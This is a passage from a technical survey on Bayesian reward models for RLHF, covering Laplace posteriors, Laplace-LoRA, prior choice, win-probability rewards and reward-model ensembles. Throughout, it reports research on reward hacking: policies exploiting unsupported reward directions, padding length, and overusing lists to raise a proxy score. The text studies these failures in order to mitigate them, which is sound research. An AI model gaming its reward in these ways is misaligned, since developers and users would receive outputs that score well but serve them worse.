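Correlations between weights matter when two features usually vary together. Suppose that in all 100 pairs the preferred response is both longer and more detailed, with a difference of 1 in each feature, and that λ = 1 and the margin is 1, as before. The data determine the sum of the two weights well but do not constrain their difference. The table gives the standard deviation of the margin for two new comparisons.

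| Form of H | Longer and more detailed | Longer but less detailed | Numbers stored for 4,096 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.22 | 1.41 | 16.8 million |
| Without σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) | 0.10 | 1.41 | 16.8 million |
| Diagonal | 0.31 | 0.31 | 4,096 |

Dropping the factor preserves the distinction between familiar and unfamiliar differences but exaggerates it. The factor is never above 0.25, so where data dominate the prior, the standard deviation is at most half as large as it should be, and the understatement is worse at larger margins. Multiplying every standard deviation by a constant can't fix this, because the standard deviations are already correct in directions without data.

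The diagonal form makes the more serious error for a guard against over-optimisation. When a policy learns to add length without detail, it moves in a direction the training pairs never covered, but the diagonal form assigns that direction no more uncertainty than the familiar one. Daxberger and colleagues also found diagonal approximations significantly worse than those that keep correlations within a layer, and recommend against them. The full matrix is practical to compute for a reward head of ordinary size, so there is little reason to use the diagonal form.

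### Extending the posterior to adapters

A posterior over w alone can't represent uncertainty about the features. Computing one over all the weights of a language model is infeasible because H would have billions of rows. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) introduced a compromise, Laplace-LoRA, in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a large model by training only a small addition to some of its weight matrices. The original matrix W stays fixed, and training adjusts two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, B and A together contain about 66,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. In the team's experiments on Llama 2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, the adapters had about 6 million weights in total.

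Even for 6 million weights, H would have 36 trillion entries, so Laplace-LoRA uses Kronecker-factored curvature (KFAC). KFAC treats layers as independent and approximates each layer's part of H by a product of two smaller matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. For an adapter, one matrix is tiny but the other is still 4,096 by 4,096, so Laplace-LoRA keeps only the larger matrix's leading directions, ten in the team's example, and updates them as it passes through the data. KFAC saves nothing for a reward head with one output, because one matrix is then a single number and the other is as large as H.

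The reward is not linear in the adapter weights, so the method also linearises the network around its trained weights θ*:

r(θ) ≈ r(θ*) + g · (θ − θ*),

where g is the gradient of the reward with respect to the adapter weights. The reward then has a normal distribution with variance gᵀΣg, where Σ is the approximate covariance of the weights. The formula has the same form as hᵀH⁻¹h, with g in place of h. For the reward head, g equals h and the linearisation is exact. For deeper layers it is an approximation, though researchers commonly find that it predicts better than sampling weights and running the original network with them.

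Fitting the posterior added little to training time and raised memory use by about 1% to 5%. On the smallest common-sense task, training took 8,442 seconds instead of 8,287, even though the team computed the curvature ten times during the run. Scoring responses with the adapter variance takes more computation because it needs a gradient for every response, while the last-layer variance needs only h, which the reward model already computes. Ono and colleagues tried computing such gradients over all the weights of a reward model and quickly ran out of memory even with fairly small models, so they restricted their method to the reward head.

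The derivation assumes that the distribution is centred on weights fitted with the prior included. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark of Bayesian fine-tuning methods, describes Laplace-LoRA as starting from an ordinary maximum-likelihood checkpoint, and the original experiments trained without weight decay, the penalty on large weights that corresponds to the prior. The prior then affects the covariance but not the centre. If a developer trained a reward head this way, weights in directions without data would stay at their random starting values instead of going to zero, and the first-order term of the expansion would not vanish. Refitting w with the penalty makes the derivation valid again.

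Yang and colleagues later applied Laplace-LoRA to reward models, using the Bradley–Terry likelihood. This gives each reward a normal distribution centred on the point estimate. They use the variance of individual rewards rather than the variance of the margin between two rewards. A change in the adapters that raises both responses' rewards equally leaves the preference likelihood unchanged, so these variances can also include uncertainty that does not affect the ranking.

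### Choosing λ

The posterior standard deviation along a direction without data is 1/√λ per unit of feature difference. In the first example, changing λ from 1 to 0.01 raises the standard deviation of the second weight from 1 to 10, but raises that of the first only from 0.22 to 0.23. A guard that relies on the posterior's spread for unfamiliar responses therefore depends mostly on the choice of λ.

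One way to choose λ is to maximise the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training labels averaged over the prior on w. The Laplace approximation provides a formula for its logarithm:

log p(D | λ) ≈ Σ log σ(m) − (λ/2)|w*|² + (d/2) log λ − ½ log det H.

The first term measures how well the MAP weights fit the labels, and the second penalises large weights. The last two combine into −½ Σ log(1 + c/λ), where the sum runs over the d principal directions of the data's curvature and c is the curvature in each. This sum penalises each direction in which the data restrict the weights to a much narrower range than the prior does. Reducing λ shrinks the second term but increases this penalty, so the best λ is an intermediate value. The method needs no held-out data, which helps when labels are scarce.

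In the two-feature example, with w* held at (1, 0), the marginal likelihood peaks at λ ≈ 0.95, close to the initial assumption of 1. Feature two has c = 0 and a weight of zero, so it does not affect this result. The method in effect measures the typical size of a weight on feature one and assumes that the weight on feature two comes from the same distribution. That assumption may be reasonable, but the training data provide no way to test it.

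Another way to choose λ is to try several values and keep the one that best predicts held-out pairs. *RewardUQ* tried 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, discarded settings with poor calibration on a validation set, and ranked the rest by a score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident errors. Each of the three values ranked highest for at least one base model. Held-out pairs from the same source as the training pairs also rarely differ in unfamiliar directions, so they barely test the model's uncertainty there. Daxberger and colleagues describe an earlier finding that tuning on held-out data alone leaves the approximation overconfident about outliers. The proposed remedy is to add a second set of unusual inputs and favour values of λ that make predictions on them uncertain. For a reward model, over-optimised responses from earlier training runs would be natural candidates, although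 they cover only failures that developers have already seen.

The choice of λ can matter more than the choice of layers. The Laplace-LoRA paper measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, on a medium-sized set of Winogrande common-sense questions.

| How the team chose λ | Point estimate | Last layer only | All adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal likelihood | 23.0% | 22.6% | 7.4% |
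| Held-out questions | 24.9% | 3.8% | 4.8% |

The last-layer version hardly helped when λ came from the marginal likelihood, but it did slightly better than the version covering all adapters when λ came from held-out questions. The two rows come from different training splits and checkpoints, so small differences between them mean little, but the change in the last-layer result is too large for that to explain. Dividing the model's outputs by one constant fitted to the same held-out questions reduced the error to 6.3% without any posterior, so much of the gain came from correcting the overall level of confidence.

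Whether the loss is summed or averaged can also change λ by a factor of thousands. As printed in *RewardUQ*, the training objective averages the loss over the n pairs, but H sums over them, with the same λ in both. Minimising the average loss plus (λ/2)|w|² is the same as minimising the summed loss with a precision of nλ. For λ = 0.01 and 62,000 pairs, the matching precision is 620, which gives a standard deviation of 0.04 in directions without data, whereas the printed H gives 10.

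### Updating the posterior as labels arrive

A posterior can also help choose which comparisons to label next. In the two-feature example, one more pair like the first hundred would reduce the standard deviation of the first weight only from 0.220 to 0.219. C and A differ by 2 in feature two and have a margin of 0, so comparing them would add 0.25 × 2² = 1 to the second entry of H and reduce the second weight's standard deviation from 1 to 0.71.

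Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) built a training loop around this idea in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*. Their reward head has about 512 weights, so the exact H has about 262,000 entries, however many comparisons are collected. A Gaussian process, the usual model for choosing comparisons in small problems, uses matrices that grow with the number of comparisons. On a ten-dimensional test function, the Gaussian process ran out of memory after 650 comparisons, while the last-layer method completed all 4,000.

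For each prompt, the method generates several responses, draws rewards from the posterior and takes the response with the highest draw. It then uses a mix of two rules to choose a second response to compare with the first. One rule favours responses with a high predicted chance of winning. The other picks the response whose probability of losing to the first is most uncertain under the posterior. This uncertainty depends on the margin between the two rewards, so it avoids the problem of shared features. A setting α between 0 and 1 controls the mix, with α = 0 using only the uncertainty rule.

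The team updated the reward model after every 200 comparisons. They also trained its last two layers, about 6 million weights, so each update changed the features and made earlier feature differences out of date. Computing H then requires a new pass over all the data collected so far, even if the factor σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) is dropped.

In the language experiment, the reward model was based on the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, and another reward model supplied the labels in place of people. After 1,400 comparisons, accuracy on new pairs averaged 59.7% with α = 0.5 and 56.1% with randomly chosen comparisons, over three runs with standard deviations of 1.4 and 2.2 points. After 3,500 comparisons, in a single run, accuracy was 63.5% with α = 1, the best setting, 58.7% with α = 0, and 54.9% with random choice. Every value of α beat random choice in both experiments. However, α = 1 ignores the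 uncertainty rule when choosing the second response and uses the posterior only to choose the first. The results therefore support sampling from the posterior more than they support choosing the second response by uncertainty.

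## When the posterior-mean reward differs from the point estimate

With a linear reward head and a Laplace posterior, a response's average reward over the posterior equals its reward under the MAP weights, however wide the posterior is. Replacing the MAP reward with the posterior-mean reward therefore changes nothing in best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning.

### Why the two are equal

The reward of a response with features h is w · h, and the Laplace posterior over w is N(w*, H⁻¹). The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so

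E[w · h] = E[w] · h = w* · h.

The covariance H⁻¹ doesn't appear in the result, so the equality holds for every response, including those unlike anything in the training data, and for the simplified forms of H as well as the full one.

In the earlier two-feature example, the MAP weights were (1, 0) and the weights had standard deviations of 0.22 and 1. Responses with features (1.5, 0), (1.5, 3) and (1.5, 5) have reward standard deviations of 0.33, 3.02 and 5.01. All three have a posterior-mean reward of 1.5.

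Best-of-n picks the same response under both rewards because they give each response the same score. In reinforcement learning, training on either reward with the same random seeds would produce the same policy. Ono and colleagues state this for Dr.GRPO, a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The advantage w · (h − h̄) is also linear in w, so using posterior-mean advantages gives the ordinary Dr.GRPO update. In their experiments with a 1-billion-parameter policy summarising Reddit posts, Dr.GRPO's win rate against reference summaries reached 55.8% and then fell to 21.0%. Averaging over a Laplace posterior centred on the same reward head would have reproduced that fall.

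The result extends to Laplace-LoRA. In its linearised reward, r(θ*) + g · (θ − θ*), the second term averages to zero over the posterior, so the mean is r(θ*). The best-of-n results that Yang and colleagues report for the point estimate therefore also apply to the posterior mean. In those results, with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, the gold reward eventually started to fall. The improvements they report come from subtracting a penalty for spread or from averaging several separately trained models.

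The no-disappointment guarantee requires a correct prior and likelihood, so it does not rule out consistent over-optimisation of a MAP reward head. When that happens, the head's Laplace posterior must be wrong about the responses the policy found, and averaging over that posterior cannot correct the error.

The posterior-mean reward differs from the point estimate if the point estimate uses weights other than the posterior mean, or if the developer averages something that is not linear in the weights.

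### Refitting the reward head

Training often stops at weights other than the MAP estimate. Ono and colleagues start their proxy reward models with a random reward head and make one pass over the preference data for Reddit summaries, or three for general instructions. The learning rate is 2 × 10⁻⁵ and the weight decay is 0.1. In the usual implementation, weight decay shrinks each weight at every step by the product of these numbers, or two millionths of its value. After 10,000 steps, a weight that the data never affect would still have 98% of its random starting value, whereas the MAP estimate would set it to zero.

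Stopping early can also leave a weight far from its MAP value. Suppose a feature differs in only two training pairs, and the preferred response had more of it both times. Without a prior, the loss keeps falling as the weight grows, so the final weight depends on how long training lasts. A prior precision of λ = 1 gives a MAP estimate of 0.67.

Refitting the head on frozen features can change which response gets the higher reward. Suppose the trained head in the two-feature example has weights (1, 0.3), where the 0.3 comes from the random initialisation. Response A has features (1.5, 3) and response D has features (1, 5). The trained head gives A a reward of 2.4 and D a reward of 2.5, so D ranks higher. The refitted head, with weights (1, 0), gives them 1.5 and 1.0, so A ranks higher.

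A developer can get close to the refitted weights without running an optimiser. Around trained weights w₀ that are not at the minimum, the negative log posterior L has a first-order term:

L(w) ≈ L(w₀) + ∇L(w₀) · (w − w₀) + ½ (w − w₀)ᵀH(w − w₀).

Completing the square gives a normal distribution with covariance H⁻¹ and mean

w₀ − H⁻¹∇L(w₀).

This is one step of Newton's method, which uses the gradient and curvature to find a minimum. If w₀ already minimises the loss without the prior, the step multiplies the weight in each principal direction by c/(c + λ), where c is the curvature of that loss in the same direction. In the example, 74 wins in 100 give a first weight of 1.05 without the prior. With λ = 1 and curvatures of 19.2 and 0, the step moves the weights from (1.05, 0.3) to (0.99, 0), which is almost exactly the MAP estimate.

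This step is easy to leave out. Cercola and colleagues describe the Laplace approximation as an addition to a trained reward model that requires no change to the training pipeline. If a developer simply centres the posterior on the trained weights, its mean reward equals the existing reward by construction, including any remaining effect of the random initial weights.

Refitting should reduce over-optimisation that exploits weights the data don't support. In the example, increasing feature two would no longer raise a policy's score, but it wouldn't lower it either. Refitting also leaves well-supported weights almost unchanged, so a head that learned from many comparisons to reward length will still reward it.

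No published work appears to have tested refitting directly, by training one policy on the original head and another on the refitted head. *RewardUQ* fits penalised heads on frozen features but trains no policies. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides a less direct test. It compares guards against reward hacking, including a reward model trained with an ℓ2 regularisation term in its loss. After one pass of reinforcement learning with that model, a judge model almost never preferred the resulting policy to the starting policy. The length-corrected win rate was 0.0%, compared with 0.1% for the ordinary reward model. The regularisation affected the whole reward model during training, so the failure doesn't rule out a benefit from refitting the head with a well-chosen λ.

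### Skew in the exact posterior

The Laplace approximation puts the posterior's mean at its mode, but the exact posterior is usually skewed. Suppose annotators compare two responses ten times and choose the same one nine times. With a flat prior on the margin m, the posterior density is proportional to σ(m)⁹(1 − σ(m)). It peaks where σ(m) = 0.9, so the mode is log 9, or 2.20.

The exact mean is easier to find in terms of the win probability p = σ(m). A flat prior on m makes the posterior density of p proportional to p⁸. The average of log(p/(1 − p)) under this density is

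1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8 = 2.72.

The exact mean is larger than the mode because the data count more strongly against low margins than high ones. A margin near 0 would make nine wins in ten unlikely, while raising the margin from 3 to 4 changes the predicted win probability only from 95% to 98%. The Laplace approximation also understates the standard deviation, giving 1.05 when the exact value is 1.33.

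With a flat prior, ranking responses by their exact posterior-mean reward can favour the one with less evidence. A response with 9 wins in 10 comparisons and one with 90 wins in 100 both have a posterior mode of 2.20, but their means are 2.72 and 2.24. With a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the response with 90 wins has the higher mean.

| Result | Flat prior: mode | Flat prior: mean | Normal prior: mode | Normal prior: mean |
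|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 wins in 10 | 2.20 | 2.72 | 1.24 | 1.30 |
| 90 wins in 100 | 2.20 | 2.24 | 1.99 | 2.02 |

The prior makes reward estimates more cautious when samples are small, and the MAP estimate already includes this caution. Replacing the MAP estimate with the exact posterior mean removes a little of it. In directions without data, the posterior equals the prior, which is symmetric about zero, so skew doesn't lower the reward of unfamiliar responses there. The exact mean is therefore unlikely to reduce reward hacking. No published policy-training experiment appears to compare the exact mean with the MAP estimate for the same reward head.

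Some Bayesian reward models don't use a normal distribution for the posterior. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) restrict both the features and the final-layer weights to non-negative values. They approximate the posterior with Weibull distributions, which are skewed distributions on positive numbers. A Weibull distribution with shape parameter 1 peaks at zero but has a positive mean.

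The posterior-mean reward in this model generally differs from the reward computed at the mode. The model also has a prior that favours few active features, and its backbone is trained together with these distributions, so comparing the model with an ordinary reward model can't isolate the effect of averaging.

### Averaging win probabilities

The Bradley–Terry reward is on a log-odds scale, and nothing in preference data implies that users benefit in proportion to log-odds. A one-unit increase in reward can raise a response's chance of beating a reference answer from 50% to 73%, or from 95% to 98%. If the developer cares about the chance of winning, the quantity to average over the posterior is σ(margin). The no-disappointment guarantee also applies to this average, under the same assumptions.

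For a margin with posterior mean m and standard deviation s, the mean win probability is approximately

σ(m / √(1 + πs²/8)).

The formula above comes from replacing σ(z) with the normal cumulative distribution function Φ(z√(π/8)), which has the same slope at zero. The average of Φ over a normal distribution can be computed exactly, and converting the result back to σ gives the formula.

The table compares four responses with the same reference answer.

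| Response | Margin m | Spread s | σ(m) | Mean win probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 3 | 4 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| X | 2 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Y | −2 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Z | −3 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The point estimate favours W, but X has the higher posterior-mean win probability. Best-of-n that ranks responses by this mean would therefore choose X, even without an explicit penalty for uncertainty.

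The reversal depends on comparing W and X with a reference. In a direct comparison, the mean probability that W beats X is above one half whenever W has the higher point estimate. If the uncertainties in their margins are independent, that probability is 0.59, even though X is more likely than W to beat the reference.

The choice of reference also determines whether uncertainty helps or hurts a response. Averaging moves every probability towards one half, so it lowers W but raises Z above Y. It favours well-supported responses when most responses beat the reference, and uncertain ones when most lose to it.

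As a policy moves further in one unfamiliar direction, m and s may both grow in proportion to the distance. The point estimate of the win probability then approaches 1, while the mean win probability approaches σ(1.6m/s), or 0.83 when m equals s. The mean still rises towards this limit, so moving further still increases the reward slightly.

Refitting the head and averaging win probabilities can work together. In the two-feature example, with a reference at (0, 0), responses with features (1.5, 0), (1.5, 3) and (1.5, 5) all have a posterior-mean margin of 1.5, but their mean win probabilities are 0.81, 0.67 and 0.61. Because the refitted weight on feature two is zero, increasing that feature adds spread without raising the mean margin. Averaging therefore lowers the reward for moving in the unfamiliar direction, provided the posterior's spread there is large enough.

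### Policies trained on win probabilities

Several teams have tried win probabilities or win rates as training rewards, but without averaging over a posterior on the reward head. In Preference as Reward (PAR), Fu and colleagues use σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reward of a reference response, and average over ten references by default. PAR uses point estimates, so an uncertain margin and a well-supported one of the same size produce the same reward.

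Their main experiment used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to train a Gemma 2 policy with 2 billion parameters. PPO also trains a second network, the critic, to predict future rewards. The table gives results after one pass over about 33,000 prompts. The win rates are against the starting policy and are corrected for response length.

| Reward | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
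| Starting policy | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Unmodified reward | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Reward rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Rescaling came close to PAR without using a win probability. Fu and colleagues also found that capping the reward or strengthening the KL penalty reduced reward hacking. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from limiting the size of rewards. Very large rewards destabilise the critic's predictions, which the policy updates depend on.

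PAR's effect was smaller with GRPO, which has no critic. PAR had only a limited effect on the win rate of the best checkpoint. It mainly kept performance high for longer, so the choice of stopping point matters less. On a second dataset, training with the unmodified reward collapsed for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, while training with PAR remained stable. Qwen 3 4B improved steadily with either reward.

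For any fixed set of references, PAR's reward rises whenever r rises, so best-of-n selects the same response with either reward. Including the posterior's spread can change which response is selected. A fair test of mean win probabilities should compare them with PAR, because an improvement over the unmodified reward could come entirely from limiting the reward's size.

Another approach compares the responses in a group with one another. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies it to image generation. A separate model judges every pair of images made for the same prompt, and each image's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. The paper attributes reward hacking partly to GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which turns tiny score differences into large advantages. The method raised the overall score on the team's own benchmark by 5.84% and reduced visible artefacts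 such as excessive darkness. In an ablation, converting the original scores into win rates also reduced reward hacking.

These win rates don't reflect how certain each comparison is. Four distinct scores give win rates of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, whether the gaps between them are large or tiny. Mean win probabilities would stay close to one half when the margins are small or poorly supported. But if every probability in a group moves towards one half by the same factor, dividing by the group's standard deviation restores the original advantages, so certainty would affect training only where it differs between comparisons.

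Rewards based on comparisons within a group also lack a fixed target, because each response is compared with others from the same policy. One response's win is another's loss, so the average win rate in a group is always one half and no policy can raise it. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) shows that GRPO still updates the policy in response to such rewards and amplifies their contribution by a factor of K/(K − 1), where K is the group size, although this contribution cannot improve the expected total. Using fixed reference responses avoids this problem and makes it possible to tell whether the win probability is rising.

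Averaged win probabilities can also be used to train the reward model. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) describes a network that outputs a mean reward and a standard deviation for each response. Training maximises the average of σ(margin) over the normal reward distributions of the two responses being compared. This favours a small variance when the model predicts the winner correctly and a large one when it does not.

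The network's mean rewards can differ from an ordinary reward model's because the two are trained with different losses. However, the standard deviations are learned outputs, and the network extrapolates them for unfamiliar responses, as it does the rewards. The formula also adds the two variances, which double-counts any shared uncertainty.

### Normalised advantages and exponentiated rewards

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation creates another non-linear quantity to average. Ono and colleagues note that the normalised advantage is not linear in w, because the standard deviation depends on the weights too. With two responses, the normalised advantages are always +1 and −1, whatever the margin. Averaging the better response's normalised advantage over the posterior gives

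2Φ(m/s) − 1.

With a margin of 1 and a spread of 0.22, the average is almost exactly 1. With the same margin and a spread of 2, it is 0.38, so the policy learns much less from the uncertain comparison. Averaging the rewards before normalising them would remove this difference, because the advantages would be +1 and −1 in both cases.

Averaging the normalised advantages over the posterior would take little compute for larger groups. A developer could draw a hundred reward heads from the posterior, score the same stored features with each, normalise the advantages under each head and average them. Weaker updates from uncertain comparisons should slow reward hacking, although in a group of two the average keeps the sign of the point estimate. Ono and colleagues ran their experiments with Dr.GRPO, which omits this normalisation, so they don't test this average.

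A non-linear average can also increase the incentive to exploit uncertainty. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies the starting policy's probability for each response by a factor proportional to e^(r/β). One Bayesian interpretation treats e^(r/β) as the probability that a response is optimal and averages that probability over the posterior. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that for a normal posterior this is equivalent to using the reward

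m + s²/(2β).

Uncertainty now adds a bonus to the reward. With β = 1, response W's margin over the reference rises from 3 to 11, while X's rises only from 2 to 2.1. Smaller values of β make the bonus larger. As β tends to infinity, the bonus disappears and the formula gives the ordinary posterior mean.

Because e^(r/β) curves upwards, possible high rewards add more to the average than possible low rewards subtract. Averaging win probabilities has the opposite effect for positive margins, where σ curves downwards. Hahami and colleagues' analysis is theoretical and includes no policy training. To reduce reward hacking, they recommend a pessimistic version that subtracts the same term.

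### Sampling weights in deeper layers

If the posterior covers adapters or other deep layers, a developer can draw several samples of the weights, run the network with each and average the rewards. Without linearisation, this average generally differs from r(θ*). To second order, the difference is half the trace of RΣ, where R is the matrix of second derivatives of the reward with respect to the weights and Σ is their posterior covariance. The difference can be positive or negative.

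LoRA adapters are a simple example because they multiply two trained matrices. Suppose the matrices are single numbers, a and b, and the reward depends on their product. The data show that ab is close to 1 but don't determine a and b separately, and the MAP estimate is (1, 1). The exact posterior follows the curve ab = 1, but a normal approximation at (1, 1) follows the straight line a + b = 2.

The sample a = 1.5, b = 0.5 has a product of 0.75, so it fits the data worse than the MAP estimate. If a varies along this line with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average product is also 0.75, while the linearised average stays at 1, which agrees with the data. This helps explain why linearised predictions tend to work better than sampling from the same posterior.

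Averaging in this example lowers the reward for familiar responses as well as unfamiliar ones, because the error comes from the shape of the approximation. The lower average is therefore not a useful form of caution. In a full network, theory alone does not determine whether the change in reward would favour or discourage over-optimised responses. Yang and colleagues used linearised rewards, so their experiments don't test sampled weights. Published policy-training experiments don't appear to isolate this effect either.

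For a linear reward head, the posterior-mean reward equals the point estimate, w* · h, and estimating it by sampling adds random error. The average of ten sampled heads is a single linear head. If a margin has posterior standard deviation s, the error in that margin relative to w* has standard deviation s/√10. This error is largest for the least familiar responses, and a policy that optimises against the same ten samples can exploit it. Computing w* · h directly avoids the error and takes less computation.

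## Averaged rewards from ensembles and other Bayesian models

Averaging the reward over a normal distribution centred on one set of weights gives the same reward as using those weights alone, whereas averaging over an ensemble of separately trained reward models generally gives a reward that none of them would give alone. Experiments with ensembles are therefore the nearest available test of whether posterior-mean rewards reduce over-optimisation.

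### How an ensemble's mean differs from its members

With k members, each with its own backbone and reward head, the mean reward is

r̄(x, y) = (1/k) Σ wᵢ · hᵢ(x, y).

Suppose five reward models score an unfamiliar response at 4, 0.5, −1, 1 and 0.5, for a mean of 1.0. A Laplace posterior centred on the first model's head would leave the posterior-mean reward at 4.

Ensemble members need different backbones for averaging their rewards to work well. If five heads share a frozen backbone and each minimises the same penalised loss, they all reach the same w*, because that loss has a single minimum. If training stops early, the heads differ, but their mean is still one linear head on the same features.

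An ensemble is only a rough approximation to a posterior. Each member resembles one draw from the networks that fit the data, nobody states a prior explicitly, and five draws are few. Still, the mean cancels errors that differ between members. If each member's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error of the mean has variance

σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

Adding members shrinks only the second term. The table shows the effect in the earlier best-of-100 example, where true rewards and errors both have a standard deviation of 1.

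| Reward used for selection | Error variance | Average true reward of the chosen response |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 1.00 | 1.77 |
| Mean of five, ρ = 0.9 | 0.92 | 1.81 |
| Mean of five, ρ = 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.98 |
| Mean of five, ρ = 0 | 0.20 | 2.29 |

### Mean, worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rewards

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reported the first systematic test on language models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used the gold-and-proxy design with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Each ensemble had five proxy reward models trained on the same comparisons, which covered 46,000 prompts. The members shared a pretrained starting point and differed only in the random initial weights of the reward head and the order of the data. The team ran one set of experiments with clean labels and another with 25% of the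 labels flipped to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

They compared three ways of combining the five scores. Mean optimisation uses the average, and worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation takes the average and subtracts λ times the variance of the scores. This λ sets the size of the penalty and is unrelated to the prior precision. Here are the three rules with λ = 0.5, applied to the unfamiliar response above and to a familiar one.

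| Response | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 4, 0.5, −1, 1, 0.5 | 1.0 | −1.0 | −0.35 |
| Familiar | 0.8, 1.0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.90 |

Averaging lowers the first model's score of 4 to 1.0, but the unfamiliar response still ranks higher. It ranks lower under the other two rules.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt and 44-million-parameter proxies, all three rules achieved higher final gold reward than the average single model, by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, only the mean eventually over-optimised.

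The team also used the gold model to judge the final responses against those obtained with single reward models. The win rates below are for noisy labels, and 50% would mean no improvement.

| Method | Proxy size | Mean | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n | 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-n | 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| PPO | 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
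| PPO | 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

Averaging alone produced most of the improvement in best-of-n, but less than half of it in PPO training. In PPO with the smallest proxy reward models, the gain was 0.8 points, well within the standard deviation of 3.4 across the five single models.

A likely reason is that reinforcement learning can move the policy towards responses on which the members disagree, and the mean doesn't penalise this. With noisy labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5-fold during PPO on the mean, but only about 20% under uncertainty weighting with λ = 0.1. Neither conservative rule fully prevented over-optimisation in PPO by itself, but each did when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to do so, which also substantially reduced its gold reward.

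Validation loss, the error on held-out comparisons, didn't predict which single models would resist over-optimisation, which is a reason to average the members' rewards rather than choose the best member. The 44-million-parameter model with the highest loss resisted it, while others with lower losses did not. Ensembles of four and five members mostly performed alike, and ensembles of three did noticeably worse.

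### Errors that all members share

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using preferences from human annotators. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each model five times for each task. This let them compare "pretrain ensembles", whose members come from different pretraining runs, with "finetune ensembles", whose members share the same run.

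The 25 reward models for a task had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, they gave their highest scores to different responses more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run scored each other's top responses higher than models from other runs did, so they shared some errors.

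Averaging helped more when the ensemble members were more varied. With the largest reward models, best-of-n summaries beat those of the starting policy 85.3% of the time for a single model, 87.3% for the mean of a finetune ensemble and 90.0% for the mean of a pretrain ensemble. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, which may have inflated all three figures. The ensembles also beat single models when a separate language model, PaLM 2, was the judge. More cautious ways of combining the scores made little difference, and the mean was usually the best or close to it. These experiments sampled at most 64 responses per prompt, whereas Coste and colleagues saw the mean over-optimise at 12,500.

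The mean is also less sensitive than other rules to the arbitrary zero point of a reward model. Suppose one member gives responses A and B rewards of 1 and 0, and another gives them 10 and 12. The mean reward is 0.5 higher for B, and adding a constant to either member's rewards wouldn't change that difference. The minimum comes from the first member for both responses, so A ranks higher under that rule only because the first member's scale starts lower. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair of responses towards zero.

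In reinforcement learning, reward hacking became rarer with ensembles but did not disappear. The team trained policies on the mean of a pretrain ensemble and identified several habits that every member rewarded:

- The share of assistant answers in list form rose to roughly 50%, from about 8% in the preference data.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and the longest passage copied from the post also doubled.
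- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

Preferred summaries in the training data were only slightly longer than rejected ones. All the ensemble members learned this weak preference and extended it to lengths the data didn't cover. Their errors on very long summaries were therefore almost perfectly correlated, and averaging helps least when errors are correlated. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) formalises this argument. Training on the mean of a growing ensemble leads towards the policy that the gold reward would produce if the members' errors average out to zero, but towards the policy that the biased mean would produce if the members share a bias.

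The posterior-mean reward of a single refitted head would keep this bias too, because the data support the weight on length.

### Ensembles of reward heads and adapters

Five full reward models take five times the memory of one, so researchers looked for ensembles that needed less memory. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared three designs with three members each, all based on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The first used three complete reward models. The second used one backbone with three reward heads, trained together. The third used a common backbone and gave each member its own head and LoRA adapter.

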